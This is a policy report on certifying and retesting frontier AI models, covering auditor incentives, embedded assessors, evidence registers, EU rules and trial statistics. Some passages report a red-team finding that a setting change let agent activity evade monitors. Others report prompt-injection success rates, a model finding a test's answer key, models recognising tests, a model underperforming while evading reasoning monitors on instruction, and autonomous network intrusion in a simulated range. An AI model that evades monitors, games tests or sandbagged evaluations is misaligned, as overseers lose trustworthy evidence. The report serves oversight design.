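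Repeating a sample of the auditor's tests is probably the part of the Gujarat system that transfers best to AI models, since a second assessor can often rerun a test remotely. The second assessor needs access to the exact version and settings that the first one used, so the developer would have to preserve them. Models also give varying answers to the same question, so the second assessor should look for differences between the two sets of results that are too large to be chance.

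Suppose an auditor reports 100 test results, ten of which are false, and a second assessor repeats 20 of the tests at random. The assessor has about a 90% chance of catching at least one false result, but only a 20% chance if just one of the 100 is false. Random checks are therefore good at exposing an auditor who cheats habitually, but the assessor should repeat the few most important tests, such as those on biological weapons, every time.

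Whether the checks deter cheating depends on what happens to an auditor who is caught. Say a false pass earns the auditor g in future business, and getting caught costs it L. If somebody repeats a share p of its tests, and each repeat exposes a false result with probability d, honesty pays when

pdL > g.

With p = 0.2 and d = 0.5, L has to be more than ten times g.

Frontier AI has a problem on both sides of this inequality. There are only a few large developers, so keeping one as a client may be worth a lot to an auditor. And if there are few qualified auditors, a threat to ban one is not very believable, because the scheme might not function without it. Central payment lowers g, and fines or a public record of failed checks could raise L without removing the auditor from the market.

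Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke auditors' accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could also run these checks by repeating tests, although it would need some of the same scarce experts.

### Publishing what auditors find

The public can normally learn from an ISO certificate that a company passed, but little about what the auditors found. Published findings would let readers distinguish a company that fixed five serious problems from one whose auditors found nothing. They would also make it easier to compare auditors. If one audit firm never finds anything at companies where its rivals regularly do, customers and accreditation bodies could ask why.

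If audit reports are published, people may simply count the findings. A developer with a thorough auditor would then look worse than one with a lazy auditor, which gives developers another reason to choose lazy auditors. Reports should therefore include what access the auditor had and which tests it ran. Publication also works better when developers cannot choose their auditors.

Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing, and the assessor would say whether the removals affected its conclusions. Existing practice is weaker. In the OpenAI investigation, the company could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work and its terms.

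They also discuss letting a developer withdraw before publication, which might persuade more companies to take part. This seems a bad trade-off for certification, because the unpublished reports would tend to be the ones the public most needed to see.

### Assessors who work inside the company

Charnock and colleagues' main proposal is an embedded assessment, in which independent experts work continuously in the developer's offices. They would have about the same access as the developer's own safety staff, so they could test internal systems, interview employees and follow up anything odd. A company can prepare for a yearly visit, but it would find it much harder to hide problems from assessors who are there every day.

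An early trial gives the idea some support. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found that changing one setting could make an agent's activity look as if it came from somewhere else, so the monitors ignored it. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A second flaw had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. An ordinary surveillance audit checks only a sample of controls and would probably have missed both flaws.

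The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors, and Anthropic's has promised continuing access. These are voluntary commitments.

Other American industries have had resident inspectors for decades. The NRC stations at least two at every nuclear plant. A slaughterhouse cannot process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

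The danger is that the assessors will come to see things as the company does. Short, Toffel and Hugill found fewer reported violations when an auditor had visited even once before, and an embedded assessor might work alongside the same engineers for a year. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that assessors who do not work at the company periodically review the findings. They would also have assessors disclose conflicts of interest and perhaps wait before taking a job with the developer. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

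Even when resident inspectors learn of a problem, they may not press hard enough. In 2017 the OCC published a review of its own supervision of Wells Fargo, whose employees had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. It found that examiners had raised 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices with the bank in 2010 but had not properly followed them up; employees kept opening such accounts for years.

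An embedded AI assessor would be in a weaker position than these examiners. An NRC inspector has a legal right to enter a nuclear plant even if the operator disliked the last report, but a developer that hosts assessors voluntarily can decline to renew the agreement. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors take serious or unresolved problems to the developer's board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body, though they accept that reporting to government may be hard to establish while the scheme is voluntary.

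The Gujarat method would also suit the embedded team. A different organisation could repeat a random sample of the team's tests, and a central fund could pay both. The embedded team would supply the detailed knowledge that visiting auditors lack, and the second organisation would have less reason to protect the team's conclusions or friendships.

Finding enough assessors may be the hardest part. The NRC's minimum for a nuclear plant is two. Applying that minimum to six AI developers would require 12 full-time experts, not counting anyone who repeated their tests. Many would have to come from the few organisations that now test new models before release, and would have to stop doing that work. Charnock and colleagues hope that demand will enlarge the profession. Until it does, they suggest periodic reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes.

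Embedded assessors would also need a broader role before a certifying body could rely on them. The proposal focuses on how developers use AI internally, including whether they can monitor and contain their own agents. A certificate for a public model depends just as much on the filters and permissions that customers encounter, so someone would still have to test them.

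## Validity conditions and changes to the model

Even an assessor who works inside a company cannot repeat every test whenever an engineer edits a prompt. Most changes do not affect safety, but a few, such as letting a chatbot spend money, can make many earlier tests irrelevant. If a certificate names only the model, the certifying body has to either ignore each change or repeat the whole assessment.

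*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates for how independently an AI agent may act. It would generally require the developer to repeat the issuing procedure when the agent's technical specification or operating environment changes. This is cautious, but a product that changes every week might always be awaiting recertification.

A certificate can instead state what each of its conclusions depends on. A validity condition is a stated assumption whose failure reopens the certificate, or ideally only the part that relied on it. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that developers should decide in advance which changes invalidate a claim, which warning signs count and how much to retest. Otherwise, monitoring may detect a change before anyone has decided how to respond.

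### A record for each piece of evidence

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register with one record for each piece of evidence. The table shows the main fields. Most entries come from the paper's invented example, a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, with dates added for illustration.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The payment server rejects refunds above the limit, whatever the model asks for |
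| Evidence | 60 forced attempts, none of which succeeded |
| Uncertainty | The true failure rate could be as high as 6% |
| Configuration tested | Exact versions of the model, prompt, tools, permissions, data sources and safeguards |
| Dependencies | Model and server check: critical. Prompt: relevant |
| Triggers | An over-limit refund succeeds; the model, a tool or the server check changes version; an alarm drill fails |
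| Dates | Tested 1 March; review by 15 April; expires 30 May |

The record also names an owner and the reassessment that a trigger requires. On the review date, the owner checks whether the evidence still holds. After the expiry date, the evidence no longer supports the claim. An authorisation to run the agent cannot outlast any of the evidence it depends on, so one test result that expires early can shorten the authorisation.

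Srivastava also sets illustrative default limits on authorisations of 90 days for the riskiest systems, 180 days for the next group and 365 days for the rest. A system's group depends on how severe and widespread the harm could be, how well the controls have performed in tests, whether the evidence is current, and how quickly somebody would notice a problem. A typical commercial model in the 90-day group would need about five authorisations in its lifetime. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that the intervals should instead follow the measured rate at which each kind of evidence decays. That would be better, but nobody has measured those rates for frontier models.

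### One agent, three changes

When a component changes, Srivastava's impact table determines what happens to each piece of evidence, based on the size of the change and how much the evidence depends on that component.

| Dependence on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Lapses |
| Relevant | Stands | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | Stands | Stands | Review |

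In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can support the existing authorisation until a set deadline, but cannot justify giving the agent more power. If evidence lapses, the claim it supported becomes unresolved, and whoever authorised the agent must reconsider the authorisation.

Suppose the refund agent gains a tool for issuing store credit, then receives a minor model update and later a major one. The results below for the two model updates are Srivastava's. The case of the new tool is added here, on the assumption that the tool is a minor change to the agent's tool list and that this list is critical to the refund test, relevant to the data test and the alarm drill, and peripheral to the speed drill.

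| Evidence | New tool | Minor model update | Major model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server blocks over-limit refunds | Retest | Retest | Lapses |
| Customers see only their own data | Review | Review | Retest |
| Alarm drill: staff step in when the alarm sounds | Review | Stands | Review |
| Speed drill: how fast the system detects a problem | Stands | Stands | Stands |

The method can miss the effect of a new tool because it counts only declared dependencies, and a record written in March cannot include a tool added in May. If the record lists only the refund tool, the new one appears to affect nothing. The assessor can avoid this by making the evidence depend on the complete list of tools. The new tool also needs its own claim and tests, because the table covers only old evidence and an attacker who cannot get a $500 refund might ask for $500 in store credit instead.

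After the minor model update, the agent can keep working while someone repeats the refund test. The number of attempts needed depends on how rare failures must be. If n independent attempts produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). It takes 29 attempts without a failure to show that the rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A computer can run thousands of simulated refunds cheaply, but a test that needs a biologist to read every answer would be much more expensive to repeat.

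The major update leaves the refund claim unresolved, so the agent's owner might have to switch off refunds until a new test is complete. The speed drill remains valid because its record does not depend on the model.

These results depend on the ratings. The refund claim is that the server check works whatever the model asks for, so a developer could argue that the model is peripheral to the claim. Under that rating, a major update would require a review, but the old evidence would not lapse. The reason to rate the model as critical is that a more capable model may find a way around the server check that the old one never tried. The developer could also get a milder result by calling a major update minor. The certifying body should therefore agree the ratings and the meaning of "minor" before anyone knows which updates are coming.

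Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions or is practical at scale, but the example shows that a developer and an assessor could follow the rules and reach a definite answer. However, a large company might have to maintain thousands of records, and an undeclared dependency could go unnoticed in any of them.

### The EU Code of Practice

The closest existing practice for frontier models is the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each Model Report to justify why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 also requires the developer to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These are validity conditions, although no certificate depends on them.

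Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers.
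- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, materially improve testing methods or suggest that the assessment was materially wrong.

The fifth ground can apply even if nobody has touched the model.

The developer generally has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish updating the report. But if the update is needed because the developer deliberately changed the model, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. A developer acting in good faith can delay sending the full update to the AI Office by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report first.

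A developer can skip the six-monthly update for one of its most capable models only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last update, the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

The first exception looks like a mistake. Attackers may have learned a lot in six months even if the model has not changed, and a scheduled update would make the developer check for this. Under the exception, an update depends on somebody noticing that one of the five grounds applies. Older models can also drop out of the six-month cycle while still on sale, once they are no longer among the developer's most capable.

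Measure 1.3 requires a separate assessment of the developer's safety framework, the document that sets out its procedures for managing risk. The developer must carry out this assessment every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its own compliance with it, is no longer adequate. It must consider whether the procedures suit its plans for the next 12 months, record where it failed to follow them and why, and make a plan if it expects further failures.

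Much of this depends on the developer's judgement about what is "material" or "reasonable". A developer could also list only extreme conditions that would almost never occur. The vagueness is partly unavoidable, since Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate. But developers can still write much more useful conditions that an outsider could check, such as "the filter blocks fewer than 90% of the attacks in the monthly test" instead of "the safeguards become materially less effective".

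The AI Office could compare the conditions that different companies list. If four companies name a new jailbreak as a reason to reopen their assessments and a fifth does not, the Office can ask the fifth why. This comparison should be manageable, because the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

### Who has to show that a change matters

The AI Act will require a new conformity assessment for high-risk systems after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI regulator, gives a new operating system or software architecture as possible examples. Schnurr (2026),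 in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that the Commission's general guide to product rules does not require companies to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that uses a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear whether a modification is substantial if the retailer retrains the tool on the latest year's applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model. The answer may depend on how broadly the first assessment described future changes.

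For systems that continue to learn after sale, the EU AI Act explicitly says that changes the provider determined and documented in advance are not substantial modifications. This gives providers a reason to describe planned changes very broadly. A plan that said only "we may retrain the system or replace its model" would allow almost anything. A good plan would also state which tests the changed system must pass.

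The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans for medical devices that contain AI. In these plans, the manufacturer defines in advance which types of change the algorithm may undergo and which performance specifications trigger a new submission (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). A similar plan for the hiring tool might allow yearly retraining on the same kind of data as long as accuracy stayed above 90% and differed by no more than three percentage points between groups of applicants.

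Such plans suit routine retraining better than a switch to a new flagship model, because they can limit only the properties that someone thought to measure. The new model might meet every accuracy limit and also be much better than the old one at breaking into the retailer's computers.

Aviation is stricter about changes to the software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft software. Under the standard DO-330, as Zietsman describes it, a tool keeps its approval automatically only if its version, requirements, documentation, required level of assurance and operating environment all stay the same. If only the environment changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply. If the tool itself changes, it needs a new qualification, and an impact analysis determines how much of the old qualification still holds.

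Under DO-330, even a one-line edit to a tool can require a new qualification if it affects how the tool's output supports the certification. A large edit may not require one if it has no such effect.

If the vendor of the hiring tool replaced its underlying model, the AI Act would first let the vendor decide whether the change was substantial. If the vendor wrongly decided it wasn't, the old assessment would stand until someone objected. Under a rule like DO-330's, the old approval would no longer cover the tool, and the vendor would have to show which parts of the evidence still applied. This stricter default is better when the effect of a change is unclear, for the same reason that an expiry date is useful.

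However, an impact analysis is harder for a language model than for ordinary software, because engineers cannot tell from the design which behaviours a new version has left unchanged. Zietsman argues that aviation's software rules do not work for AI systems for a related reason, and would instead apply their principles to documents such as system prompts. A certifying body could still use the stricter default for changes to models, tools and permissions, but it would need test results to decide which evidence remains valid. It could approve routine changes in advance, as the FDA does.

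Schnurr notes that general-purpose products have no initial conformity assessment defining an intended purpose, so it is hard to say what a change modifies. A certificate for a named configuration would provide a baseline for judging changes.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a certified filter lets through 5% of dangerous requests, and each weekly patch multiplies that share by 1.05. After 20 weeks the filter lets through about 13%, although each patch added less than one percentage point.

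R-BED's impact table could miss the combined effect of 20 weekly patches to a filter. If the filter's rating in the evidence is "relevant", a patch never triggers any action. If the rating is "critical", a person reviews every patch, but may compare each one with the previous week's version and approve all 20. Srivastava acknowledges that the method does not model accumulated patches and leaves users to set a limit.

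Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check of whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though the benefit would have to justify the extra work. As with a family of models, the check should compare the current version with the one the assessor tested. A limit on measured drift would be better than a limit on the number of patches, because twenty spelling corrections in a prompt may change behaviour less than one new line. In the filter example, the certificate might require a full retest if more than 7% of dangerous requests got through, which would happen after seven weeks.

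### Changes nobody announces

The register does not help if nobody reports the change. Schnurr finds that the AI Act has few rules on how companies should tell each other about modifications. For example, it does not appear to require a company that modifies another company's system to notify the original provider. A developer that sells access to a model may also know little about what its customers have built with it.

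Customers may know just as little about the developer's changes. Some developers test a new version of a model on a live product by randomly sending it a share of users' requests. Two people using the product at the same time could therefore get answers from different versions, only one of which an assessor has examined.

A change to one product can also undermine the certificate of another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan agreed in advance, so the first system probably needs no new assessment. But the alarm system now receives scores on a different scale from the one its provider tested, and may miss patients whose condition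 is getting worse. The alarm system's record should therefore list the risk scores as a dependency, and someone must be responsible for telling its provider about the update.

Contracts can require notice of updates, and regular automated tests would catch some changes that nobody reports. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes a map of everything an agent depends on and a list of minimum conditions the agent must meet to count as working. Software would check these conditions on a schedule and after known changes.

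The proposal is designed to catch operational failures, but the same approach could catch some safety problems. If a model normally refuses 95% of dangerous requests, a test using 200 of them would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 90%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It would often miss a smaller fall, or one confined to a single subject. The tester should keep the requests secret so that the developer cannot train the model to refuse only those.

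### When the change is a safety fix

If every change to a model requires a lengthy review, a developer may put off improvements. Schnurr warns that defining substantial modification too broadly could have this effect. Microsoft and Apple, which would benefit from a narrow definition, were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared, but the problem is real. The EU's extended certificates for older medical devices apply only if the manufacturer makes no significant change to the design, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep outdated designs.

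Delay also does direct harm. Suppose a flaw in a model allows 50 successful attacks a day, and the developer has a fix that would stop 90% of them. If the fix has to wait two weeks for an assessment, 630 attacks that it would have prevented will succeed.

The Code of Practice probably allows a quick fix if the developer is only tightening a filter, because this would rarely undermine the justification for the model's safety. It is less clear whether the Code allows a quick fix that involves retraining the model, since it lists further training as an example of how a model can change materially. A cautious developer might therefore delay a useful fix to complete a full assessment first.

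Exempting every update a developer calls a safety fix would be too generous, because retraining a model to resist one attack can weaken its resistance to another, and the same update could include a new feature. Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, offers a useful test. According to Schnurr, the test is whether an update introduces new threats, makes new attacks possible or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

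A certifying body could let the developer immediately release a fix that only restricts what the model can do and is easy to undo. The developer would notify the assessor the same day and complete a retest within, say, two weeks. R-BED's retest category already works roughly like this, because the old evidence remains usable until the deadline but cannot support any new powers. The developer could not immediately release a fix that also gave the model access to a new tool.

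### Certificates that downgrade themselves

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate's status changes automatically if one of its conditions fails. The certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access, and would define which changes are material. If the developer made a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. Developers would tell auditors about planned changes in advance, giving auditors a chance to finish the review before release.

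For a suspension or revocation to work, buyers have to see the certificate's new status. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a public, machine-readable and tamper-evident log of suspensions and revocations, so that insurers, regulators and the businesses using a system all have the same information. A company's software could then stop sending requests to a model as soon as the model lost its certificate.

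*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which is about cybersecurity products, goes further and proposes certifying that an AI agent is constantly attacking a product to find weaknesses and report them for repair. It calls this "a live subscription rather than a snapshot". But a product enrolled in such a programme can still have many weaknesses, so buyers would also need to know what the agent had found and how quickly the developer had fixed it.

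A downgrade could also restrict what the system is allowed to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that trades securities without supervision until monitoring suggests that instructions hidden in outside content are influencing it. The agent then loses permission to trade by itself, but it can still analyse securities and propose orders of up to $1,000 under human control. This seems better than shutting the agent down, because an operator who can keep part of the service has less reason to resist the downgrade.

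The main practical danger is false alarms. Suppose a developer makes 200 harmless changes a month, the monitoring software wrongly flags 5% of them, and an auditor takes three days to clear each one. There will be ten false alarms a month and, on average, one under review at any time. If they arrive at random, the certificate will have full status only about 37% of the time, and buyers will soon ignore the downgrades.

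Brundage and colleagues also warn against overreacting to changes. One remedy is to downgrade only the affected claim, so that doubt about the refund limit does not affect the claim about the protection of customers' data. Another is to make the downgrade automatic only for clear-cut events, such as an unapproved model version or a disabled filter. An auditor could review ambiguous signals, such as a small fall in the refusal rate, before the certificate's status changes.

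## New findings about an unchanged model

A model can turn out to be more dangerous than its certifier judged, even if its developer has changed nothing. Someone may find a better way to bring out its abilities, connect it to new tools or get past its safeguards. Someone may also discover that the original test was faulty, or that a similar model can do something dangerous. Under the EU's Code of Practice, discoveries like these are grounds for updating a risk report. A certifying body has to decide how hard to look for them and how much evidence should be required to reopen a certificate.

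### Better elicitation and new tools

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training, such as better prompts and access to a web browser. It compared them by estimating how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Fine-tuning alters the model, but prompts and tools can improve its capabilities without changing the model that the assessor tested.

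That review ran no experiments and covered models that are now very old. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at Britain's AISI later measured the effect of one simple form of elicitation, letting a model work for longer. They gave six models much larger budgets of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, than published tests usually allow. Raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. A larger budget added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but about one point or less on two software tests and a medical one.

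Models varied widely around these averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. In half of the attempts, the testers told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A hacker often gets such feedback automatically, because a stolen password either works or doesn't. In a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models AISI tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores were only a lower bound on what they could do.

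New tools can make a bigger difference. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write a harness for a weaker one. A harness is software that routes questions, supplies prompts and checks answers. The task was to work out what the characters in short scenarios know and want. The best harness raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 49% to 91% without changing the model. Much of the gain came from moving the reasoning into computer code, which may be impossible for a task such as growing a virus. But an attacker can use the combined system whether the model or the code does the reasoning.

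McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models make better use of large budgets, while Qian and colleagues found that the weaker of their two target models gained more from a harness. If both patterns hold for dangerous tasks, an assessor retesting an old model should build it a new harness before paying for longer runs. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, METR found in 2024 that the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version on some agentic tasks.

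### New attacks, faulty tests and similar models

Safeguards can look worse over time because attackers improve. *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), found that attackers given ten tries could still get past models' defences about half the time using prompt injections, which hide instructions in the material a model reads. If the tries were independent, each would need only a 6.7% chance of success, so a certificate could truthfully report that a model resists 93% of attacks even though an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within ten tries.

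The same safeguards can also score very differently depending on who attacks them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often several models refuse requests written by automated attackers. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI expected this because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI also retests new models against old jailbreaks, which is sensible but cannot reveal methods nobody has thought of yet.

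Sometimes the test is at fault. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the system card, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a medical test because it had set up the test wrongly. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found the answer key while taking a test of web research. A score obtained that way is weak evidence of research skill, though it may show something else worth knowing about the model. A certifying body that learns of such a fault should reopen every certificate that relied on the test, including certificates for other developers' models.

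A finding about one company's model can also cast doubt on another's. In April 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished the attack. Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. So when one model proves dangerous, an assessor has reason to retest any model that programs about as well.

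This also applies to open-weight models, after a delay. In 2025, they trailed the frontier by six to ten months on AISI's hacking tests. AISI has since measured smaller gaps, but it warns that open-weight models may not match the latest advances as quickly.

### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a harder simulated network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run (12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

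Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a way into its earlier networks but not into this one. The models started on a computer connected to the network, without login details, and had to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they received only this goal. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

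| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no successes | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped at 50 million, as it did in the smaller hacking exercises, it would have recorded at least half of these successes as failures.

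Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automatic protection but no human or AI defenders to respond to an intrusion. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, as if they had already broken through the outer defences. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

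Other features of the tests may have led AISI to underestimate the models. Zorz notes that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The test did not change OpenAI's risk ratings. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, at the model's release on 3 September, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at launch in mid-November. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so OpenAI may have known the result before the launch.

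AISI's result adds independent support for the ratings. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second criterion, though the configuration mistake weakens it somewhat.

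If OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra a lower rating in September, the December result would have been a clear reason to reopen that rating. GPT-5.6 Sol is a less certain case. OpenAI rated it "High", one level down, and it failed AISI's test, but a later tester with a better harness might get a different result from the same model.

### Models that recognise tests

A retest can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish test transcripts from real-use transcripts in a set of 746. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

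The scores are imperfect, partly because models rate some companies' transcripts as more test-like than others', a bias that Li and colleagues tried to correct. Li and colleagues measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it notices one unprompted and acts on it.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's thoughts about being tested affect its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often a model acted covertly, and a study of open-weight models in which doing so had little or no effect on the answers. Developers often report how many transcripts contain a remark about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without saying so.

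A model might also underperform deliberately. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could do this without alerting the monitors that read its reasoning, but only after OpenAI had told it to evade them. OpenAI found no sign that the model generally behaves worse than its predecessor.

Whether a model recognises a test matters more for some results than others. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have broken into Zero Energy without the necessary skill, whatever it thought about the situation. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill or held back. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, because the model may behave well only when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. A certifying body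 could likewise treat a clean result as unresolved when the model probably knew it was being tested.

### A rule for retesting

A certificate could require a retest every few months, and sooner if a major new elicitation method appears or a similar model proves dangerous. The assessor would use the best current harness and attacks, with a token budget large enough that increasing it no longer helps much. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the assessor should not certify that the model lacks the ability.

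The certificate should also set the threshold in advance, for example that the model breaks into a specified kind of network in fewer than 10% of attempts. Otherwise the developer and the assessor will already know the result when they argue about what counts as dangerous, and the developer will have a product to protect.

The assessor should compare the threshold with the upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the evidence. A failure here means a bad outcome, such as a successful break-in or a bypassed filter. A model that has never failed in 12 trials has an observed failure rate of zero, but a model that fails 20% of the time would also have no failures in 12 trials about 7% of the time.

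The refund agent in Srivastava's register passed 60 trials without a failure, and its record put the possible failure rate at up to 6%, the upper end of the usual 95% interval. An agent that failed 6% of the time would pass all 60 trials only about 2.5% of the time. If the assessor accepts a 5% chance of such a misleading result, the bound falls to 4.9%. For n trials without a failure, this lower bound is approximately 3/n. The table also lists a cost of $168 per trial, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

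| Trials with no failures | Bound, 5% chance of being fooled | Bound, 2.5% chance | Cost at $168 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 26% | $2,016 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 6.0% | $10,080 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% | $50,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% | $504,000 |

An assessor therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, or about 3,700 under the stricter standard. Allowing for one failure raises the number to about 4,700, and the assessor has to choose that number before starting. Automated tests of a filter can be this large, but half a million dollars is a lot to spend on one claim about one model, so assessors will probably have to settle for weaker claims when tests are expensive.

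Even 3,000 trials may provide less evidence than they seem to. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which 3,000 rewordings of one question would not be. It also covers only the kinds of attack tested, and a real attacker will look for others. The right threshold also depends on how many dangerous requests people send, since a filter that misses one in 1,000 will miss about 1,000 in a million.

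Using the upper bound on the failure rate puts the burden of proof on the developer, as an expiry date does. If a model has had no failures but the bound is still above the threshold, nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. The assessor should keep testing until a fixed deadline and not let the developer add new tools or permissions in the meantime.

### False alarms from repeated tests

The smallest test that can meet a 10% threshold is 29 trials with no failures. But a fairly safe model that fails 1% of the time has about a 25% chance of failing at least once in 29 trials. If a certificate depended on 20 such tests every month, the model would cause about five false alarms a month.

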